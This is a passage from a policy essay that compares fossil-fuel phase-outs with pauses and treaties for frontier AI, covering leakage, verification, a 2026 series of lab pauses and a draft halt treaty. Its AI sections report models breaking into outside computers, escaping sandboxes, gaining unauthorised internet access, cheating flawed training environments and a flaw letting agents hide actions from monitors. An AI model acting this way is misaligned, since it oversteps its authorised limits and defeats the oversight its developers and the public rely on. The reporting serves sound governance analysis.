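Cleaner air would be an earlier and more certain benefit. Burning fossil fuels produces fine particles that cause heart and lung disease. In 2021 Erin McDuffie and colleagues attributed about 1 million deaths a year to this pollution. Karn Vohra and colleagues estimated 8.7 million for 2018, and in 2023 Jos Lelieveld and colleagues estimated 5.1 million. The researchers disagree mainly about how much a given increase in pollution raises the risk of death.

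Ord's estimate of a one-in-a-thousand risk over a century, applied to 8 billion people, implies an average of 80,000 deaths a year, less than a tenth of even the lowest estimate for air pollution. That figure leaves out future generations and any harm from warming short of an existential catastrophe. Governments could also prevent many of the pollution deaths with filters and cleaner engines, without giving up fossil fuels. Still, the case for a phase-out rests mostly on ordinary deaths and damage, which governments can compare with the cost, so it does not depend on climate change being an existential risk.

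### Leakage

If one country stops producing oil, others may produce more. Suppose a country withholds 100 barrels a day. The price rises a little, so producers elsewhere pump 50 more. World consumption falls by only 50 barrels, so leakage is 50%.

The result depends on how strongly buyers and other producers react to the price. If a 1% rise in price makes consumers buy *d*% less and other producers supply *s*% more, then:

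net cut as a share of the oil withheld = *d* / (*d* + *s*)

When both numbers are 0.3, half of the cut leaks away. If other producers respond twice as strongly, so that *s* is 0.6, two-thirds leaks away. In 2018, Peter Erickson and Michael Lazarus applied this reasoning to a proposal to stop leasing US federal land for oil production. They estimated that each barrel left in the ground would reduce world consumption by about half a barrel (range 0.2 to 0.6), which means leakage of 40 to 80%.

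Leakage weakens the case for acting alone, but even the highest of these figures leaves a fifth of the cut in place. Limits on demand also cause leakage. If Europeans burn less oil, the price falls and people elsewhere can afford more. Factories may also move to countries with weaker rules, which the EU tries to prevent by charging importers for the carbon emitted in making steel and some other goods. A 2012 comparison of 12 economic models by Christoph Böhringer and colleagues found leakage of 5 to 19% when a group of rich countries cut emissions on its own.

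Limiting supply raises the price and limiting demand lowers it, so a group of countries that did both could largely cancel the two effects. If the group cut its production and consumption by 100 barrels each, the world price would hardly move. Other countries would have little reason to pump or burn more, and global consumption would fall by nearly the full 100 barrels. Fergus Green and Richard Denniss made the wider case for doing both in *Cutting with Both Arms of the Scissors* (2018). They add that a company that has already paid for an oil field will keep pumping even at low prices, so it is easier to stop a field before it is built. The countries at Santa Marta have large shares of both supply and demand, and could try limiting both without waiting for the United States or China.

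### Checking that countries comply

A phase-out would be easier to verify than nuclear disarmament. Oil fields, coal mines, pipelines and export terminals are large and fixed, so satellites can photograph them. Satellites can also detect burning gas and large methane leaks. Investigators can compare a country's reported exports with its customers' reported imports.

These records are imperfect. In 2015 China revised its statistics to show that in some years it had burned up to 17% more coal than it had reported. Tanker crews carrying Iranian oil in defiance of American sanctions switch off the transponders that report their ships' positions. Analysts still estimate the trade from satellite images, but this monitoring has not stopped it.

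Small monitoring errors matter much less for fossil fuels than for nuclear weapons. A 1% error in accounting for the world's plutonium could hide enough for hundreds of weapons, whereas a 1% error in counting coal leaves 99% of the restriction in place. A country that cheated would gain revenue or cheaper energy but no sudden military advantage. Warming also depends on emissions over many decades, so other countries would have years to respond after discovering a violation.

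### Who would bear the losses

Weak verification therefore explains little of the resistance to a phase-out. The larger problem is that the benefits go to people all over the world while much of the loss falls on particular investors, workers and governments. An oil field or power station becomes a stranded asset when it loses its value before its owners expected to stop using it. Jean-François Mercure and colleagues estimated in 2018 that falling demand for fossil fuels could destroy $1 trillion to $4 trillion of wealth in this way, in present value. They expected some of this loss even without new climate policies, because of electric cars and more efficient technology. In their model the United States, Canada and Russia lost heavily, while importers such as China and the EU gained.

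In 2022, Gregor Semieniuk and colleagues traced the ownership of 43,439 oil and gas production assets and found that a plausible change in expectations about climate policy would wipe out more than $1 trillion of future profits. Most of the loss would fall on private investors in rich countries, including people whose pension funds own shares in oil companies. A follow-up study in 2023 found that the richest tenth of Americans would bear about two-thirds of the American losses. Rich governments could therefore protect poorer savers fairly cheaply, although wealthy owners have more influence to use in resisting a phase-out.

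A phase-out would be harder for governments that rely on oil revenue, because it would reduce the money they need to build new industries. IISD's *What Happened in Santa Marta?* warns that a badly managed one could put their budgets at risk. The research group Carbon Tracker estimated in 2021 that 40 oil-dependent states could lose about $9 trillion of revenue over two decades. Nigeria's minister said at Santa Marta that oil makes up about 80% of the country's exports, and an adviser to its government told reporters there that Nigeria's message was to "phase down", not phase out.

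Debt also makes it harder for some countries to stop expanding fossil-fuel production. Tzeporah Berman, who founded the treaty campaign, said that some would like to stop but are starting new projects "just to feed their debt" (AP's *Countries end Colombia fossil fuel summit with focus on next steps* (2026)).

In 2023, the IEA expected a path to net zero to create 30 million clean-energy jobs by 2030 and put about 13 million fossil-fuel jobs at risk. Despite this encouraging total, a coal miner may not live near a battery factory or have the skills to work there.

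Ecuador's experience shows how difficult it is to arrange compensation for leaving oil in the ground. In 2007 President Rafael Correa offered not to drill under Yasuní, part of the Amazon rainforest, if other countries paid $3.6 billion, about half of the oil's expected value. By 2013 Ecuador had received only about $13 million, and Correa allowed drilling. Ten years later, 59% of voters chose to stop it. Donors may have doubted that future governments would keep the promise, and many oil-producing countries could have asked for the same deal. The Montreal Protocol's fund needed a few billion dollars for equipment, whereas compensating the owners of oil would cost trillions.

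### Bans in Denmark, New Zealand and Colombia

In December 2020 the parliament of Denmark, then the EU's largest oil producer, agreed to issue no new exploration licences and to end production by 2050. The government expected the decision to cost about 13 billion kroner, then roughly $2.1 billion. Danish output had been falling since 2004, and the French company Total had recently withdrawn from the planned licensing round. Companies kept their existing licences, which gave them three decades to recover their investments. Parties on both the left and right supported the agreement, so a change of government was less likely to undo it.

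New Zealand's ban had weaker political support. In April 2018 Jacinda Ardern's government announced that it would issue no new permits for offshore oil and gas exploration. Companies could keep their existing permits, and exploration on land continued in the Taranaki region. The main opposition party promised to reverse the policy. It led the coalition that took office after the 2023 election, and Parliament repealed the ban in July 2025.

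A gas shortage helped the case for repeal. Output from existing fields had fallen faster than expected, and electricity prices rose so sharply in the winter of 2024 that some factories closed. The ban can explain only a small part of the shortage, though ministers blamed it, because new offshore fields usually take about a decade to start producing and companies could still explore in the areas they already held. It may, however, have discouraged them from investing there. The new government also offered NZ$200 million to buy stakes in gas fields, which suggests it did not expect repeal alone to bring companies back.

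Colombia has followed a similar course. President Gustavo Petro, who took office in 2022, stopped awarding new contracts for oil and gas exploration. His successor, Abelardo de la Espriella, took office in August 2026 promising to revive exploration, according to PBS News' *Coalition to move away from fossil fuels presses ahead without Colombia* (2026). The new environment minister says the restrictions contributed to gas shortages and forced some industries to use dirtier fuels.

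The Danish decision was the easiest to sustain because the industry was already declining and the opposition had agreed to it, though three countries are too few to establish a general pattern. In New Zealand and Colombia, voters saw shortages at home, while the benefit to the climate was small and spread across the world. All three governments restricted new exploration and left existing production alone, so none has yet tested whether voters would accept closing working oil fields.

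## Pauses by AI companies, 2023 to 2026

A few companies train nearly all frontier AI models, so a halt would require persuading far fewer owners than a phase-out of fossil fuels. Campaigners called for a halt in 2023 and again in 2025, without success. In the summer of 2026, two of the leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, stopped parts of their work after their models broke into other organisations' computers.

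### The open letters of 2023 and 2025

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published the letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The laboratories would use the time to write shared safety rules, and outside experts would audit their compliance. The letter also called on governments to impose a pause if the main developers did not quickly agree to a public and verifiable one. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk.

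No leading developer paused. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, which it released in December as a rival to GPT-4. In July Musk announced his own AI company, xAI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. He also said that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, so a six-month pause might have had little effect on the company. But there was no agreed way to tell before training whether a model would be more powerful than GPT-4, and no company could check what its rivals were doing.

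In October 2025 the institute published a shorter statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI substantially more capable than humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. More than 100,000 people signed, among them Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Companies could keep improving today's products under the prohibition, so it would cost less than the pause proposed in the 2023 letter. The statement did not specify who would judge whether scientists agreed, or how a company would know in advance that its next model would be superintelligent.

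### Anthropic drops its pledge

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became too capable for its safeguards. It dropped the promise in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety rules. According to Semafor, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

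States make the same argument from rivalry about weapons, and it has some force when several companies are only months apart. But it lets a company drop its promise just when competition is strongest, and every competitor can use it.

OpenAI still had a rule of this kind in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. In August 2026 it said it would slow the development of Astra, its next model, until it had the right safeguards. The framework required this, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios thought this might be the first time a leading laboratory had committed to slowing one of its models because of the model's hacking ability.

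### OpenAI's first pause

Two events led OpenAI to slow down. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, agents built on its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then found early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level in its framework. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

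OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes several overlapping pauses. Immediately after the incident, the company stopped running its most capable models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon allowed code to run again, with restrictions, then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume.

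It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. The company held back its largest planned training run for longer. Smaller runs, other research and product work continued, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place, but kept some smaller experiments on hold (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 1 September 2026). In the same post, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and judged its safeguards good enough for release. It released Astra two days later, less than four weeks after announcing that it would slow development (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

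The evidence for that decision came mainly from OpenAI's own tests. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the July incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of tests and Astra never did. But about one request in twelve still got past Astra's refusals, leaving other safeguards to catch it, and a simulation cannot show how a model will behave in every real task.

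### Anthropic's pause

On 30 July, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computers in three incidents during testing. Five days later the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a similar incident in its own work.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated 31 August, says the company paused cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models by outside testers, and briefly paused its own. For several weeks it also stopped using higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. By the end of August, both kinds of testing and most of the reinforcement learning had resumed. Some environments were still waiting for human review, and others for better monitoring software.

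The company had slowed some of its work before these incidents became known. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month, because staff were creating environments faster than they could check them. They found problems in more than 10% of the environments, including tasks that a model could complete only by cheating. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work that spring, and its product teams stopped developing most new features.

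Anthropic suspects that the freeze prevented worse incidents. To test this, its researchers trained a model on 80 flawed environments. In simulations, the model tried to escape its test system and attack other systems, while Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. But in September Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed problems this severe in its models.

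### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI paused again after 20 September, when a research model got limited internet access during a training run that was supposed to be offline. The company ended the run and said it would never resume training that model. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the company then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and all use of them with tools. The pause would last until the company had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested its defences further.

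This stop was broader than the one in August. The incident also showed that OpenAI could be slow to stop even a single run. Its systems failed to end the run automatically, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. Under the rules OpenAI had described in August, staff had 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before pausing an activity that set off one of the most serious alerts.

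On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. OpenAI had called the original Astra its "most aligned model to date" at the beginning of the month, so good results for one version evidently did not guarantee good results for the next. A company that shelves a release can still study the model, use it internally or train a successor.

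OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their restricted environments and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and tightened its network controls before restarting reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models.

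### Who could check the pauses

OpenAI told the White House about the plan to delay Astra, but it did so voluntarily. The public learned the details from the companies, often after the work had restarted:

| Company | Work that stopped | Length | When the company disclosed that it had resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models for release | Two weeks | 18 August |
| OpenAI | Largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | 1 September |
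| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments | Several weeks; some still paused on 31 August | 31 August |
| OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days | 23 October |

Anthropic was probably already holding back some training in mid-August, but outsiders could easily have missed this. The company said then that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted its policy with OpenAI's. In early September Nolan (2026) described Anthropic as the second of the leading laboratories to reveal a pause.

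In October METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems that they had found earlier in the year. One could have let AI agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anthropic also planned to have METR independently review its incidents. Such reviews can show whether a company's precautions work, but confirming that it has stopped training would take continuous access to its computers.

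OpenAI and Anthropic also set their own conditions for resuming and decided when they had met them, as the flu researchers did in 2013. That is less worrying in a pause to repair security flaws than in one meant to establish whether a technology is safe at all. A company whose models have just broken into someone else's computers has good reason to fix the problem, especially if it is preparing to sell shares to the public, as both companies are.

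The pauses are good evidence that a company can stop important parts of its work at short notice and accept some delay. They are much weaker evidence about whether it would stop for years, since neither company gave up a product line or fell far behind a competitor, and both expected to start again soon. A longer pause by one company would also leave much of the danger in place, because OpenAI expects many other developers' models, including open-source ones, to soon reach capabilities comparable to its own.

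### Calls for a coordinated slowdown

Anthropic had made a similar point in June 2026, before the incidents, when it said that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI so that safety research and society could keep up. A real pause would require several large companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules they could all verify, according to an AFP report carried by Channels TV. Anthropic expected this to be harder than nuclear arms control because training is easier to hide than a missile silo.

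This call for a joint pause is consistent with Anthropic's decision in February to drop its pledge to pause on its own. Critics in the industry and the White House accused the company of exaggerating the risks to slow its rivals. Anthropic would benefit if its competitors stopped, but under the rules it described, it would have to stop too.

The summer's incidents brought more support. Some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its employees signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to ask for greater coordination over the speed of development. In its 31 August post, the company called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" as soon as possible. The word "lawful" matters because competitors that agree to limit output may break antitrust law, so a joint slowdown could need the government's permission.

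Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 12 September in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that spending more on safety was not enough and that companies had to improve their models more slowly, although progress would "still seem fast". His plan had three steps:

- Companies would give independent evaluators permanent access to their systems, like that of an employee.
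- The industry would coordinate the pace of development.
- Governments would cooperate internationally.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did. NDTV (2026) reported that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same and that Musk wrote "Dario is right". If the evaluators' access is as wide as Amodei described, they could check whether a company has paused, which nobody outside could do in August. None of the three promised to stop training or named a date for slowing down.

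Senator Bernie Sanders said their agreement was a start, "but it's not enough". He urged President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping of China to negotiate a treaty to pause AI and ban superintelligence. His bill would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States and create a cabinet department to police the industry, according to Maura Barrett (2026) in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. It would bind American companies whether or not other countries followed. Several groups have drafted treaties that would bind other countries too.

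At the United Nations later that month, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, and Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Anthony Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but asked every country to go further by licensing AI companies and halting the most dangerous work, particularly on systems that could improve themselves with little human help.

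Trump used the same meeting to reject any international scheme to govern AI. American officials have repeatedly argued that slowing down would give China a decisive strategic advantage. This is a serious objection to a pause by the United States alone, but a weaker one to a verified pause that includes China. The Trump administration has accepted some oversight, and in June Trump signed an order giving the government 30 days for a preliminary review of the most powerful American models before their release.

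The United States and China have at least agreed to talk about AI. After Trump met Xi in September, the US government announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and what it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The channel could help the two governments avoid misunderstandings after an accident, but it commits neither to slowing down, and the day after the announcement Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

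## A treaty to halt frontier AI and how it would be verified

A joint halt would need rules that let the United States and China verify each other's compliance. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, published a full draft of such rules in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They argue that developers are not on track to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, before someone builds superintelligence. They want a halt until alignment is solved, which could take decades. They acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist today.

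### The main terms

The draft limits AI training by the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a training run uses:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site, and it may use only listed methods |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an older model, above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Banned |

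Companies had already trained 50 to 100 models above the upper limit by mid-2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they chose a low limit on training compute. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty's technical body could exempt safe uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

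An executive council would govern the treaty. At first its only members would be the United States and China, the two leaders in AI. It would decide by consensus, and either country could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency the head of the technical body could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Countries that joined the treaty could buy AI chips and use them under supervision. Other countries would rarely be able to buy any, which would give them a reason to join.

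A country that broke the rules would first face sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, other members could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or, as a last resort, attack its data centres. They could do the same to a country outside the treaty. Members would promise not to retaliate against a proportionate attack. This promise would matter most with nuclear-armed states, but they would be the least likely to keep it, because they are unlikely to accept an air strike on their own territory as legitimate enforcement.

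A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but would first have to hand over or disable its large groups of chips. Scher and colleagues concede that this would be hard to enforce, since North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

The halt has no fixed end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift it once researchers had been solving alignment problems for years, experts agreed that the researchers' methods worked, and a single AI project was proceeding cautiously under worldwide monitoring. The treaty's articles do not include these conditions. Because the council acts by consensus, either the United States or China could prolong the halt by refusing to relax it.

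### The limit of 16 chips

Within 120 days, each member would have to place every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (a common AI chip) in a declared, monitored site. Large data centres could stay where they are and keep their current owners. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many.

The chip limit is meant to make a banned training run impractically slow on unmonitored hardware. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, and about twice as many at 8-bit precision, which stores each number less exactly. Suppose that someone trains a model at 8-bit precision and gets half the chips' top speed, which Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic:

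- 16 chips × 1,979 trillion × 50% is about 1.58 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second.
- At that speed, 10<sup>22</sup> operations take about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days.
- 10<sup>24</sup> operations take 100 times as long, or two years.

At 16-bit precision, both times would double. Under the faster assumptions, 1,000 chips would reach the upper limit in 12 days, and a data centre with 100,000 would reach it in under three hours. The halt would therefore depend on inspectors knowing where the larger groups of chips are and what those chips are being used for.

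### Why the treaty restricts research

Limits on computing power would weaken if researchers kept finding more efficient ways to train models. In recent years, the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold each year. Five more years at that rate would reduce it by a factor of 3<sup>5</sup>, or 243. A training run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would then produce a model as capable as one that takes about 2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today. A run of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, small enough to need no approval, would match one of about 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP today, which the treaty bans. Governments would have to keep lowering the limits until they were monitoring home computers, and Scher and colleagues consider such monitoring wrong even if it were possible.

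Progress can also come in jumps. One estimate is that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of average progress. An entirely different approach to AI might need far fewer chips.

The draft would therefore restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on training models across scattered sites, and on designing or manufacturing better AI chips. Chips that use less electricity for the same work would make a data centre easier to hide. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. The boundary would often be hard to draw, because a better way to train a medical model might also improve a general one. The technical body would have to rule on such cases.

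### Finding the chips

Inspectors would have to check that declared chips follow the rules and that nobody is hiding others. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the United Nations' advisers, calls computing power one of the most promising areas for verification because frontier AI requires it.

New chips would be easier to track than existing ones because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns, and two or three firms dominate production of the memory they need. Inspectors could register chips at the factory and follow them to a declared data centre. They would also need access to the supply chain China is building. Taiwan could not easily sign the treaty because of its disputed status, but it already accepts nuclear inspections under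 an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar one for chips.

Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could easily find data centres with 100,000 H100s, and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect groups of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Governments would have to search for the smaller ones at home, using sales records, compulsory reporting and interviews with the technicians who build data centres. The legal limit of 16 chips is far below what a foreign government could detect on its own, so enforcing it would depend on each member searching its own territory honestly.

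According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them into data centres. Chips that securely reported their own location would reduce the need for visits, but that technology is still at an early stage.

### Checking what the chips do

A data centre can use the same chips to train a new model or to run an existing one. Inspectors could look for signs of training in the site's power use, heat and network traffic. They could also ask the operator to declare each task, then rerun some of the tasks themselves to check that the results match. Another option is to slow the connections between chips, because training, at least with the methods of 2025, requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does. If inspectors could not be confident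 that the chips weren't being used for training, the treaty would require the owner to switch them off.

Tamper-resistant monitors inside the chips could eventually replace many inspectors. In 2024 Onni Aarne and colleagues estimated that monitors that could withstand tampering by a skilled government would take two to five years to develop, though weaker versions might be ready in months. More than a year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress.

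Verification would be harder if existing models could do AI research, because inspectors would then need to check how people used them. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously good enough for this to matter much. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time a treaty takes effect. If that is right, a treaty will be harder to verify the longer governments wait.

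### Monitoring research

Research is harder to monitor than large-scale training because it can take little equipment. Peter Barnett found in 2025 that researchers had developed about half of the innovations in two leading models with less computing power than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually need more chips. If it tried to use a monitored data centre, inspectors could notice an unfamiliar method in its training code.

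The number of people who can advance frontier AI is also small, probably thousands or tens of thousands. Officials could interview them, place auditors in former AI companies and reward informants. An American programme for reporting financial fraud offers informants 10 to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher guesses that criminalising the research would cut it to 1 to 10% of its former level, but calls the figure speculative.

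Scher lists 28 possible ways to verify or support limits on research. Together with the proposals for chips, they vary greatly in how ready they are:

| Task | Available now | Still needs development |
|---|---|---|
| Finding chips | Site visits, sales records, power data, intelligence | Chips that securely report their location |
| Checking their use | Resident inspectors, cameras, switching chips off | Tamper-resistant monitors, proof of which model is running |
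| Checking research | Interviews, informants, signed statements from staff | Trusted automatic review of code, proof of what data trained a model |

### Secret projects

Scher considers undeclared data centres the most difficult problem. A secret project could use them to test new methods or to run AI systems that do the research. Once such systems are good enough, the project would need few scarce experts, so fewer people could inform on it. The Soviet biological weapons programme had a huge staff, yet it went unchallenged until one of its directors defected.

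Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Any member could request one, up to 20 times a year in each country, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the executive council would first have to approve the inspection by consensus, which is a serious gap because the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. No single country can do that under the chemical convention.

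Scher and colleagues rely partly on intelligence to make up for this. The technical body would give the United States and China everything it learned, members would promise not to interfere with one another's satellites and other monitoring, and informants and their families could claim asylum abroad. These measures would probably reveal a very large secret data centre but could easily miss a small one. How much a missed data centre mattered would depend on what a small project could achieve, which would depend on how well the research limits worked.

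### Plan A

A rival proposal would slow development first and stop it later. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about advanced AI, published *AI 2040: Plan A*. The plan expects superintelligence in 2030 if governments do not act, and recommends delaying it until 2040. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarises the timetable: the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race, development would continue under inspection until AI matched top human experts in 2035, and a five-year pause would follow. *AI 2040 Is a Governance Plan, Not a Forecast* (Buteau) notes that many other companies and countries would meanwhile nearly catch up with the frontier.

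Pausing later, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, would give inspectors more time to prepare and let people benefit from better AI in the meantime. Researchers could also use the more capable systems to work on alignment. Scher and colleagues doubt that this would succeed, since the first such systems might be unable to solve the problem or might not be trustworthy. They also want to stop before AI can automate AI research, because after that point inspectors would have to monitor how people use models as well as how they train them, which is harder. The later pause would require both kinds of monitoring from its first day.

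According to a summary in *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the plan would track 98.5% of AI chips. The verification technology would take one or two years to develop, and governments would have about ten years before someone could build up computing power that inspectors could not track. If the world had computing power equal to 10 million H100s, the untracked 1.5% would equal 150,000 H100s. On the assumptions above, those chips could complete a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about two hours if they were all in one place.

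Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that many essential verification systems do not exist yet, according to the project's own assessment. Work on some of the most important ones, including physical inspection, has not started or is behind schedule. Algorism, in a sympathetic critique, calls Plan A the best published blueprint but thinks its weakest part is people's conduct, not technology.

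Unlike the draft treaty, Plan A would also make AI research public. In online discussion after its release, one critic feared that someone would publish a training method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Defenders replied that the plan is meant to slow such discoveries, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant asked what would keep a deal stable if only the American and Chinese governments knew of such a method, since each could secretly use it. Openness would make secret progress easier to notice, but it would also give every discovery to countries outside the agreement.

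### Gan's model of a shrinking response window

The economist Li Gan modelled how long a pause between two rivals could last. In the model, the leader is six months ahead of the follower, and both stop improving their AI. If the follower secretly restarts, the leader's response window is the time it has to discover this and resume its own work before the follower overtakes it.

If the follower started a secret programme at the beginning of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. This is longer than its six-month lag because much of its progress comes from copying the leader, and it has less to copy as it gets closer. Both countries continue to add chips during the pause, so a programme that starts later has more computing power and catches up sooner. It would need 8.6 months if it started a year into the pause and 5.7 months if it started after two years.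 A later start therefore leaves less time to respond, even though the visible gap between the two countries has not changed.

Gan then asks whether the countries could afford enough monitoring to deter cheating. In the illustrative example, each country receives 2.5 units of benefit if both keep the pause, 3.2 if it breaks out and its rival does not respond, and 1.0 if both race. The calculation has four steps:

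- If the rival discovers a breakout in time, it restarts and both countries end up racing. With a chance *p* of discovery, a breakout is worth 3.2 − 2.2*p* on average. It is no better than the 2.5 from cooperating once *p* reaches about 32%.
- Discoveries come at random, at an average rate of *m* a month. The chance of one within a window of *w* months is 1 − e<sup>−*mw*</sup>, which reaches 32% when *m* × *w* is 0.383.
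- Monitoring costs each country 27 × *m*. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will pay for a rate above 1.5/27, or 0.0556 a month.
- The window must therefore be at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.9 months. It falls below that after month 18.9.

Cheaper monitoring would make the agreement last longer, while a slow response would shorten it:

| Cost of monitoring | Restart takes no time | Restart takes one month | Restart takes two months |
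|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Month 31.8 | Month 30.6 | Month 25.4 |
| As in the example | Month 18.9 | Month 14.8 | Month 10.9 |
| Double | Never starts | Never starts | Never starts |

In the example, 31.8 months is close to the end of the three-year pause. The leader would then resume on schedule, before a secret programme could overtake it.

The dates depend on several strong assumptions:

- Computing power doubles every six months throughout the pause. If it doubled every three months, cooperation would last only to month 10.9.
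- The follower has much less computing power than the leader. If the two had equal amounts and the follower copied nothing, it would catch up in 4.4 months and the agreement would never start at the example's monitoring cost.
- The follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If that window shrank as well, cooperation might end at month 12.4.
- Being overtaken during the pause is a decisive loss, even though the leader would still be first to build AI better than all human scientists after resuming work.
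- Inspectors raise no false alarms, the only response to cheating is to restart development, and a country that breaks out cannot change its mind.
- The benefits and monitoring costs are invented, and the cost covers only money, leaving out any military secrets that inspections might reveal.

Gan presents the dates as an illustration, not a forecast. The model shows only that cooperation is possible until then, and both countries might still choose to race. At the minimum level of monitoring, 68% of attempted breakouts would not be discovered in time. That level of monitoring is enough to make cheating unattractive on average, but it would be poor protection against extinction.

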